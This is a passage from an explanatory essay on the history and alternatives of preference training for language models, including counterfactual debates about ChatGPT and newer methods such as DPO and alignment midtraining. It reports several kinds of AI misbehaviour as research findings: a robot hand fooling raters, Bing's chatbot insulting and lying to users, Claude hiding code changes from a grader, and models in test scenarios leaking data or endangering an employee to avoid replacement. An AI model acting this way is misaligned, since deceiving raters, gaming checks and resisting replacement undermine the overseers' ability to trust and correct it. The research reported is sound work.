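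The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage in a comparison of larger models. The raters had also spent thousands of hours on careful comparisons, whereas the imitating model learned from whatever Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford a control model trained on an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries. The result therefore doesn't separate the benefit of comparisons from that of careful human work.

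InstructGPT extended the method in 2022 from one task to nearly anything that customers asked for. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. They preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. InstructGPT also won 73% of the time against a version trained only to imitate human-written answers. Of these comparisons, the last comes closest to testing preferences against imitation, but it's uneven because InstructGPT learned from the same demonstrations and then from the rankings as well.

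The low cost of post-training helped preference training spread. The training made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss OpenAI called an "alignment tax". OpenAI removed most of it by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* states, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." Preference training had a low tax, and it made a product that customers liked better. In 2023, Casper and colleagues listed GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat as systems trained with the method.

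The earlier projects also made the later ones easier. The 2019 team released its code, the 2020 team released its comparisons, and the InstructGPT team adopted the whole procedure. Economists would call this self-reinforcement, though it happened on a small scale, since Christiano worked on all four projects and the last three came from OpenAI.

### Why comparisons looked better than imitation

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic asked when it pays to learn from comparisons at all. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared three ways of learning to tell good answers from bad, using models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters:

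- **Imitation:** the model trains only on good answers. To compare two answers, the researchers check which one the model finds likelier.
- **Pass/fail discrimination:** the model learns to score correct answers above incorrect ones, such as computer code that passes its tests above code that fails.
- **Ranked preference modelling:** the model learns to score the better of two answers higher, where quality is a matter of degree.

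On the tasks with degrees of quality, preference modelling was far more accurate than imitation, and its lead tended to grow with model size. One of these tasks used the 2020 Reddit summary comparisons. On the pass/fail tasks, learning from both good and bad examples gave little or no advantage over imitation.

Askell and colleagues find it fairly intuitive that comparisons have an advantage over imitation when quality comes in degrees. Someone training by imitation must either keep only the best examples, which leaves little data, or have the model copy many mediocre ones. With comparisons, the model can learn which of two mediocre answers is better without copying either.

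This result favoured preference training for two reasons. First, most requests to an assistant have better and worse answers but no single correct one, and comparisons help with requests of that kind. Second, the reward model sets the target for the reinforcement learning that follows, and the Anthropic team expected the final model to improve roughly in step with it. A method whose advantage grew with model size therefore looked promising for a company building larger models. The result gave much less reason to use preferences where a program can check the answer, and later training methods have used such checks.

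The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than people might draw from it, because it measured how well models judge answers, not how well they write them. It included only three ranked tasks, and the team acknowledged that the line between ranked and yes-or-no tasks can be ambiguous. For example, code either passes its tests or doesn't, but its quality is a matter of degree. The imitation models were also unusually strong on code because they had already been trained on a lot of it. Still, the study gave developers a reason to choose comparisons on their merits before the method became standard.

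### What the method took for granted

The borrowed ideas came with premises that suited their original uses. Lambert and colleagues list four assumptions from the older theory:

- Human preferences and goals exist.
- All of them can be quantified and measured.
- A higher reward means better behaviour.
- The problem of maximising reward has a best solution.

It is reasonable to assume a measurable goal and a best way to reach it for many machines, such as a controller that has to move a robot arm with as little energy as possible. A request for career advice may have neither. Some economists doubt that preferences are stable things inside people, and see them as a convenient summary of habits, duties and social expectations.

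Lambert and colleagues add six "presumptions", which practitioners mostly leave unstated. Three are that limited data is enough to find the best solution in a complex setting, that shifts in people's preferences with time and context do no harm, and that choices between pairs can stand in for human values. The other three are that one reward model can represent many people, that the finished model's preferences come only from the data collected for the purpose, and that training draws on users' preferences evenly.

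The assumption about where preferences come from conflicts with the method's mathematics. The starting probability ρ stays in the solution, so any leanings the base model picked up from the internet carry over into the result. The assumption that one model can represent many people is also doubtful. InstructGPT's contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor to save money. The reward model cannot distinguish a real difference in values from a lapse of attention.

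This argument is historical and conceptual and doesn't measure how much harm the assumptions do. OpenAI's researchers didn't hold all of those assumptions. They wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mainly their contractors and themselves, rather than to "human values".

### Fixable and unfixable limits

The 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues sorts 23 problems into two kinds. It calls 13 of them tractable, meaning that developers could deal with them by doing preference training better. The other 10 are fundamental, in the sense that a method that fully overcame them would no longer be preference training. The main ones are:

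| Where the problem arises | Fixable within the method | Needs another method or extra safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgements | Biased, careless or malicious raters; raters who lack relevant information | People cannot judge very difficult work; a model can mislead them into approving; richer feedback costs more effort |
| Reward model | Testing it is difficult and expensive | One score cannot capture a person's changing values or a diverse society; the reward model can learn the wrong pattern from correct data; strong training exploits its errors |
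| Trained language model | Unstable training; weakness against adversarial prompts; biases from the base model; less varied answers | The model can fail in new situations even if every reward was right; reinforcement learning can favour seeking power |

Some problems with human ratings can be fixed. In one experiment, raters watched a robot hand on a flat screen, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. A second camera angle would have shown that it wasn't. There is no similar fix for another experiment that the survey cites, in which raters had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors.

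Comparisons also lose information about how much people care. In an example from the survey, option A is always worth 1. Option B is worth 10, but in 60% of cases people overlook its merits and think it is worth 0. Even by these flawed estimates, B is worth more on average (0.4 × 10 = 4). But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher.

In these formulas, a 60% win rate for answer A over answer B corresponds to a score difference of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training and β is 0.1, the trained model gives A 98% of the time. If B is what 40% of people want, they get their preferred answer only 2% of the time.

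Casper and colleagues describe their distinction as soft, and it also needs care because several of the fundamental problems are not specific to preference training. Any trained model can fail in unfamiliar situations, and strong optimisation of any imperfect score risks reward hacking. These problems support the survey's main recommendation not to depend on the method alone, but they don't show that the field would have been better off with an alternative. The loss of information in comparisons and the averaging of many people's preferences into one score are more direct objections to choosing preference training.

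In a later, harsher critique, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) accept that feedback training has improved language models but call it "woefully insufficient" for safety. They object that companies train for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness without defining these terms, and often leave raters to interpret them. They argue that safety also depends on who uses a system, for what purpose and under which institutions, and that ranking answers does not capture these factors.

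Defenders of the method reply that they never meant it as the whole solution. Christiano told TIME that it was "a very early and natural step", and OpenAI's 2022 paper also calls its work a first step. Researchers proposed to build on it by training other AI systems to help people judge tasks that are too hard to judge unaided, and several of these proposals use preference training. The InstructGPT team acknowledged that work on present-day models does not directly address the problems that would arise only with superhuman ones, but thought that evidence about what works from a system in real use outweighed this disadvantage.

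## Would preference training have been adopted anyway?

By early 2023, some people in AI safety thought Christiano's "natural step" had been a mistake. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and its main training method came from researchers who wanted to make AI safer. Christiano published a defence of his work from 2017 to 2020, and Oliver Habryka, who runs a discussion site popular in the field, disputed it in a long public exchange. They disagreed about whether the research had done harm, and much of the argument depended on what would have happened if Christiano and his colleagues had not worked on preference training.

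### Two explanations of ChatGPT

Christiano thought that someone would certainly have developed preference training eventually. His own team had done it before it mattered commercially, and he thought others would have done it once it did. He gave the example of John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models after GPT-3's success and whose team, Christiano believed, had built ChatGPT. In Christiano's view, Schulman would have arrived at preference training or something equally good without any help.

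Christiano also doubted that the method explained ChatGPT's success. He expected that the product would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. He gave more weight to the fact that OpenAI had trained the model to talk directly with ordinary users, made it easy to try, and released it to a public that hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. A member of the ChatGPT team later similarly said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year.

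Habryka replied that preference training was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that it had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots. Companies' earlier attempts had failed mainly because they couldn't stop the programs from saying controversial things, and he thought it would have been much harder to get such fine control from written examples.

He also pointed out that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own preference-training pipeline by the time of ChatGPT. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He didn't count Schulman as an independent case, since Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from the work if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have stayed away, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

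Habryka recalled Christiano once arguing that if a lack of preference training were holding back sales, more commercially minded researchers would already be working on it. This argument is weak in a young field, where a method can be valuable for years before anyone tries it. But the lack of commercial work doesn't support Habryka's position much either, since laboratories had little reason to build an expensive pipeline for chatbots before anyone knew how well chatbots would sell.

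Christiano attributed the disagreement to temperament. He tends to think fundamentals determine how a technology develops, and he believed Habryka gave more weight to chance.

### How good was the alternative?

OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another participant had tried to get interesting dialogue out of text-davinci-002, with poor results, and found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out.

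This comparison can't settle the matter. OpenAI may also have given the newer model better data. The older model had already been trained to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and lacked only the reward model and the reinforcement learning. If the two models were close, that would suggest developers could have skipped the reinforcement learning, not that they could have done without human ratings. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over a version that only imitated human-written answers is better evidence, and suggests a clear but not overwhelming advantage.

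Averages may also hide the difference that mattered to companies. One participant guessed that preference training was only slightly better than imitation at producing good answers but much better at preventing bad ones. Another objected that accuracy on ordinary test questions is weak evidence of how a product will respond to users who try to make it misbehave.

Cost would also have favored preference training. The essay *RLHF is just barely RL* mostly plays down the method but still calls it useful, because an average rater can pick out a good poem more easily than write one. Any company that paid people to improve its chatbot would have encountered this difference in effort, whether or not it cared about safety.

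### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft seemed to provide a test in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, codenamed Sydney internally, ran on a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT did. Tom Warren of The Verge recounts that within days it was insulting users, lying to them and sulking. *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a collection of examples with a long discussion, drew attention to the contrast with ChatGPT, which also made things up but rarely threatened anyone.

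Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suggested that Microsoft had skipped preference training. Simon Willison, in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, wrote that the idea fitted some of his own suspicions. Branwen's case had several parts:

- Microsoft had launched the chatbot less than three months after ChatGPT, which left little time to build a preference-training pipeline. OpenAI also had good reason not to share its expensive human ratings.
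- Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering for responsible AI, had described the safety work in some detail. She spoke of fine-tuning, simulated conversations with hostile users and automatic labelling of the results, but not of reinforcement learning from people's ratings.
- The failures looked like those of an imitator. A model that has only learned to continue dialogues will tend to follow one hostile line with another, because that is how hostile dialogues usually go. Small errors therefore build up, whereas ChatGPT tended to return to its normal manner.

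Habryka took the episode as strong support for his side. If Branwen was right, Microsoft had used the next best method and ended up with a product Habryka called economically unviable. He predicted Microsoft would have to turn to preference training to fix it.

Others in the exchange thought Microsoft had simply done imitation training badly. Bing's chatbot repeated itself a lot, and one participant noted that text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, although both were trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Habryka was sceptical and offered to bet that more imitation training would still leave failures much worse than ChatGPT's.

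The two chatbots differed in other ways. Bing's could search the web, where it found news stories about its own outbursts, and its long conversations gave users more room to provoke it. Fortune (2023) reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, blamed users who led it down "a hallucinatory path" and said the company might experiment with shorter conversations. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

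Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4. According to Warren's summary of a later Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI had warned Microsoft against moving too fast with an unreleased model that might give inaccurate and strange responses. The Journal reported that OpenAI was concerned that the model hadn't had more training.

Branwen and others took these reports as confirmation that Microsoft had skipped preference training, but neither report says so. Charles Duhigg later contradicted that view in The New Yorker, writing that hundreds of workers prompted Microsoft's version of GPT-4, compared two answers side by side and chose the better one, hundreds of thousands of times in all. Duhigg doesn't make clear whether this happened before the February launch. Branwen suspects it came afterwards, as a repair.

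It is still likely that the chatbot had little or no effective preference training at launch, but Microsoft hasn't published a full account of the training. The episode is also weaker evidence for Habryka's view than it first appears, because it shows that a rushed chatbot can go badly wrong, not how well a careful team could have done with imitation. If Branwen's chronology is right, the episode also supports Christiano's view, because a commercial team with a public embarrassment to fix took up preference training within months, although Microsoft did have OpenAI to learn from.

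### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities research as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano called this unreasonable. They disagreed partly because of a misunderstanding. Christiano first took the figure to be about OpenAI's valuation and investment in OpenAI, but Habryka meant investment across the whole industry.

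Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, that it could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that successful products explained about half of the variation. Products would then explain $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would need to account for only 8% to 20% of that to reach $10 billion, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

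Another participant thought the totals were far too high. If one large company spent $50 billion in a year, at $300,000 per person for salary and $600,000 for equipment, it would be paying for about 55,000 people. The participant guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together.

Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, because it came to an increase of only 2% to 5%. He also corrected the statistics in Habryka's favour. The variances of independent causes add up, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 separate causes worth $10 billion each could account for that (100 × 10² = 100²), and each would explain only 1% of the variance.

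Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much the money changed when artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT it would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly towards general intelligence than most AI spending does. He also worried about the number of companies joining the race, and about a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

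These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to preference training, which would make the method's share at least four to eight weeks. If Christiano is right that imitation would have done nearly as well, the share is close to zero. Nobody has measured these quantities, and both men acknowledged that they were guessing, but their estimates still show how small a shift in dates they were arguing about. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, complains more broadly that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

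### Who adopted it, and how they learned of it

Habryka asked for examples of teams at other organisations that had adopted the method without direct links to Christiano's circle. This is the right kind of evidence, but the record contains few good candidates.

| Developer | Early system | Likely route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Helpful and harmless assistant, April 2022 | Staff from OpenAI |
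| DeepMind | Sparrow, September 2022 | Shared staff and joint research |
| Baidu | Ernie Bot, March 2023 | Published methods, after ChatGPT |
| Google | Bard, March 2023 | Published methods, after ChatGPT |
| Meta | Llama 2-Chat, July 2023 | Published methods, after ChatGPT |
| Alibaba | Qwen, September 2023 | Published methods, after ChatGPT |

Sparrow is an exception to Habryka's claim as he worded it. DeepMind announced it two months before ChatGPT, and *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023), a report from MIT, lists it beside ChatGPT and Claude as a well-known application of the method. But DeepMind had ties to the method's early development. Leike worked there when he co-wrote the 2017 paper with Christiano. Geoffrey Irving, who had started the OpenAI team that first applied the method to language models, later moved to DeepMind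 and worked on Sparrow.

By 2023, later adopters could read OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers and see how popular ChatGPT was, so they didn't need to discover preference training themselves. Their speed in adopting it shows that the method was easy to copy and worth copying, but not whether they would have invented it.

Google came closest to developing preference training independently. It described LaMDA in January 2022, a few days before OpenAI announced InstructGPT as its default model. LaMDA wrote several possible replies, scored them using what it had learned from crowdworkers' ratings, and gave the user the best one. This resembles using a reward model, but Google used the scores to choose between finished replies rather than for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had published its summarisation work in 2020, so Google may not have reached the idea independently, but LaMDA suggests that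 a large company working on chatbots would have collected human ratings and learned from them anyway.

### The method, its date and its origin

The general method of learning from people's judgements of a model's answers would probably have been adopted anyway. Robotics researchers had developed versions of it before OpenAI existed, Google was using ratings in its own way, and judging answers is easier than writing them. It is less certain that developers would have chosen reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano thought that if they had not, the most likely reason would be that some cruder method worked just as well. For example, developers could have sampled many answers, kept the highest rated and trained on those, as OpenAI did with text-davinci-002.

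The timing of adoption depended more on chance. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He nearly ran the first project with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. An early attempt with language models in mid-2017 looked too weak to pursue, so even a determined team had to wait for better models. Without that team, companies would still have had a strong reason to develop the method by about 2023, when chatbots were becoming a business. A delay of a year or two therefore seems more likely than one of five or ten.

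One commenter argued to Christiano that safety researchers had either achieved nothing by building preference training, because others would have built it anyway, or had sped up dangerous technology. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way can matter even if it was bound to happen. He had wanted a working basic method so that researchers could start on harder problems, though he admitted that follow-up ideas such as AI debate had needed much larger models than he expected.

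The origin in safety teams was the most contingent of the three. It depended on a few people who wanted to test a plan for controlling future AI and worked at a laboratory that was also building the leading language models. A product team could have developed much the same technique a little later to reduce complaints, but it would have had less reason to call the result alignment or to base later safety research on it.

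## Has training moved away from human preferences?

The classic design for preference training combines human raters, a reward model and reinforcement learning. Since 2022, developers have found ways to do without the raters, without the reward model and, in mathematics and programming, without preferences altogether. If developers had been locked in to preference training, replacing a major part would have taken too much effort, and later methods should have made only small changes to the design. Developers have been slower to change the order of training, in which a base model first learns from a vast amount of internet text and only afterwards learns how to behave.

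### What developers disclose in 2026

Google is the most explicit about training on human preferences. In its July training-data summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family, a document required by EU law, Google (2026) lists instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data as the data used in post-training. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* had the same list in November 2025, and Google repeats it for Gemma 4.

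Other developers say more about their aims than their methods. Anthropic (2026) writes that its autumn models went through "substantial post-training" to make them effective assistants that act in line with the values in Claude's constitution, a document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. It also attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data (the text a base model learns to predict) to how answers are graded during reinforcement learning.

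OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions examples of office work by experienced professionals, synthetic data from older OpenAI models, and conversations from ChatGPT users who have not opted out. It doesn't mention preference data, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using it, because the EU form for the summary has no question about it.

### Replacing the human rater

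Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. It replaces many of the human judgements with an AI model's judgements, guided by written principles:

1. The developer writes a list of principles, such as a rule to prefer the less harmful answer.
2. The model answers a provocative request, criticises its own answer in the light of a principle, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.
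3. The model then writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle.
4. A reward model learns from the judge's choices, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

Constitutional AI keeps most of the classic design, including the comparisons, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. In the original version, people still judged which answers were more helpful, and the AI judged only which were less harmful. Replacing some human ratings with AI ratings reduced costs and the inconsistency between raters. The method also put the intended values into a text that outsiders can read and criticise, whereas thousands of separate ratings are hard to inspect.

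A constitution still needs interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model to a judge whose statutes and precedents don't settle the case at hand. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that people who make rules for the future don't know what situations will arise and haven't fully decided what they want. The same is true of people who write a constitution for an AI. A principle against harm leaves the AI judge to work out what counts as harm in a situation nobody foresaw. The AI judge's idea of harm comes from its own training, which may have included human ratings.

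Developers can also name the traits they want and reward them directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They mixed a small amount of these into OpenAI's ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better than a comparison model with the same computing budget on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered areas such as deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour outside health.

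The model was harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts. It also held up better when the researchers trained it on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the extra robustness may come partly from reinforcement learning in general.

### Removing the reward model

In 2023, researchers at Stanford showed that developers could train a model on people's choices without building a reward model first. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), follows from two formulas in the classic design. The first makes an answer's final probability π proportional to ρ × e^(r/β), where ρ is its starting probability and r its score. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

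r = β × log(π/ρ) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given request. The second formula, which predicts people's choices, uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels:

P(first preferred) = σ(β × log(π1/ρ1) − β × log(π2/ρ2))

The formula no longer includes a reward model. The developer only has to measure how much the probability of each answer has changed since training began and adjust the language model until these changes fit people's recorded choices.

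In the earlier example, two answers start at 50% each and β is 0.5. Before training, both logarithms are zero, so the formula predicts that people would pick each answer half the time. If training moves the answers to 88% and 12%, the formula gives 0.5 × (log(0.88/0.5) − log(0.12/0.5)) ≈ 1.0. The same score difference led to 88% and 12% in the classic method, and it again predicts that people would pick the better answer 73% of the time.

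DPO keeps the human choices, the formula used to interpret them and the penalty for drifting from the original model. It drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning, which makes it simpler to run. But the model learns only from pairs that somebody has already collected, while a reward model can score new answers as they are produced. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a commercial service that takes the same kind of data, a request with one preferred and one rejected answer, so customers can now do their own preference training.

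### Replacing preferences with checks

Some answers don't need anyone's opinion. A program can compare the solution to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with such rewards works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, usually writing out its reasoning first.
2. A program gives each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
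3. Training makes the attempts that beat the group's average likelier and the others less likely.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which NVIDIA used to train a recent Nemotron model on mathematics, code, science and multi-step tool use, compares each attempt at a problem with the average for its group. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The full method also rescales these numbers by how much they vary within the group. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

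This departs furthest from the classic design, since it needs neither raters nor a learned reward. It also suits the pass/fail tasks where preferences helped least in Anthropic's 2021 experiments.

Automated checks have not ended reward hacking. During some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from the automated grader to pass. When Anthropic later asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to summarise records of these sessions, the model mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time.

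| Method | What it replaces | What it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI feedback | Human raters, for some or all judgements | Comparisons, reward model, reinforcement learning |
| Direct preference optimisation | Reward model and reinforcement learning | Comparisons, choice formula, penalty for drifting |
| Checkable rewards | Comparisons and reward model | Reinforcement learning towards a higher score |

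Learned rewards took over, despite the worry raised on a forum in 2019 that hand-written rewards would keep them out. For mathematics and code, developers later returned to checkable rewards that a programmer can write down. They could not have moved so easily in both directions if they had been locked in.

### Using preferences from the start

All three methods begin with a finished base model. In February 2023, about a year after OpenAI made InstructGPT its default, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested an alternative. The paper argued that it was wasteful to let a model learn bad habits from internet text and then try to remove them.

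The researchers trained small models from scratch on three tasks: avoiding offensive text, not revealing personal information, and writing Python code in the standard style. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text. The researchers compared ordinary pretraining with five ways of using the scores. One dropped low-scoring documents, another trained the model away from low-scoring passages, and two gave more weight to higher-scoring text.

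The fifth, conditional training, worked best overall. It puts a "good" or "bad" label in front of each sentence, and the model learns to predict both the text and the labels. Users then prompt the model with the "good" label. The model can still learn facts and grammar from offensive text while also learning which text is offensive. On a scale where lower is better, the average score for offensive text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary pretraining on general language tests but did worse on a coding test.

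The team also compared using the labels throughout training with adding them only later:

| When the model learned from the labels | Personal information score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Throughout training | 0.0013 |
| Second half only | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth only | 0.0023 |

Even a tenth is far more than developers usually devote to post-training. An automated adversarial search for prompts that would draw out personal information took ten rounds to get the fully labelled model to the level a late-trained model reached after one.

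The study gave reason to investigate further but not to abandon the default. Its models had 124 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the smallest InstructGPT. The "human preferences" came from software that detects insults, names and style errors, and nobody knew whether the approach would work for a quality as vague as helpfulness. Korbak and colleagues also left the classic method out of the comparison because their attempts at reinforcement learning did not produce competitive results. Even so, Google soon used similar labels on part of the pretraining data for its PaLM 2 model, with good results on offensive text.

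Cost is a likely reason so few followed. A developer can repeat post-training many times on one base model, but must train a new base model to test each new idea about pretraining. That expense would have discouraged developers even if preference training had never existed, so it is not evidence of lock-in.

### Changing what the base model reads about AI

Interest in pretraining revived because of a different concern. The internet contains many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to predict such text may also learn that AIs behave this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI.

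For one model, the team filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents. For two others, it added synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI always behaves well in one set and badly in the other. Each set made up about 1% of the training text. The team tested the models by having them choose between two actions in such a situation, for example whether to make a successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

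| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, new situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples therefore helped much more than removing bad ones. The effect persisted after post-training, which included DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues report that average performance on seven tests of ability fell by no more than 4 percentage points.

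After post-training, however, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI did better than the unfiltered one. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about toxicity and misuse, while the test was about deception and power-seeking, so the comparison understates what post-training could do. The test was also multiple-choice, so it measured which action a model picked from a description, not what it would do with real tools.

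Most of the benefit came from midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that here made up the last 10% of base-model training. A developer can therefore try the method with much less compute by starting from an existing base model.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a larger model similar to o4-mini. The team trained it on 230,000 of the same documents, then used checkable rewards to train it to reason. They left out safety training because it might have hidden the documents' effect. On the original multiple-choice questions, the good documents still helped and the bad ones still hurt, but both effects were smaller. In ordinary conversations, the two sets of documents mostly had similar effects. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, neither set made a clear difference on average.

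Further reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents. Scores on nearly all the conversation tests rose during training on mathematics, code and reasoning, although none of that training was about safety. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped in conversations simply by making the topic of alignment more prominent to the model. It also warns that it tried only one kind of document and may have used too few.

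### Teaching the reasons before the behaviour

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026), an Anthropic study, used a more specific kind of document. A model specification describes how a model should behave and why. Developers usually teach it through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, in this case conversations in which the model behaves as intended. But the same examples can fit several principles, and they don't show which one the model should learn.

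The team therefore added a stage before fine-tuning that trained the base model on many synthetic documents discussing its specification. In their first test, the fine-tuning data consisted of conversations in which the model stated preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. One specification attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another to a liking for American things. Two copies of a small Llama model were trained on documents about different specifications and then went through identical fine-tuning. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability specification preferred affordable art, transport and clothes, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

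The team then turned to agents. In the test, a model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and has an opportunity to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained why fear of being shut down distorts judgement, and borrowed from Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without any tools. The figures below are rates of harmful behaviour:

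| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to this result. With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same level. This advantage may shrink for developers who can do a lot of fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues increased the number of examples to 80,000, Qwen3-32B did about equally well with and without the documents, as long as the examples included reasoning.

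Models that had learned only bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules added, and 2% with explanations of the same length added instead.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that later training can easily override such lessons. The study used an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crews. A model with about 110 billion parameters trained on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

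The team then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the cheapest crew and repeated the fine-tuning. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recited the charter and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit.

The models only partly followed rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in this model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. In another model, replacing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on answers without written reasoning cut the benefit of the documents from 34 percentage points to 8.

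These experiments use an artificial task, and most conditions have only one training run. Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods. They also cite Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that the effects of similar documents can last through some reinforcement learning. The disagreement is mainly about how much conflicting or incomplete post-training the lessons can withstand, and real post-training data usually contains conflicts.

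### Cheap to change, or changed only in part?

Developers may have replaced preference training piece by piece because switching was easy. The parts of the classic design are much easier to separate than keyboards and typists. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and the same training code can use the score whether it comes from a model of human choices, an AI judge or a set of software tests. A developer could therefore change one part without rebuilding the rest. Google still lists human-preference data alongside its other ingredients, which also fits this explanation, since human judgements remain useful for requests that no program can check.

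The other reading is that developers have kept training a finished base model towards approved answers through every change, and only the source of approval has varied. Anthropic describes its 2026 models as pretrained and then post-trained to make an assistant, which would also describe InstructGPT. Specification midtraining still relies on fine-tuning afterwards. Korbak's team showed in 2023 that starting earlier could work, but larger public experiments followed only about three years later.

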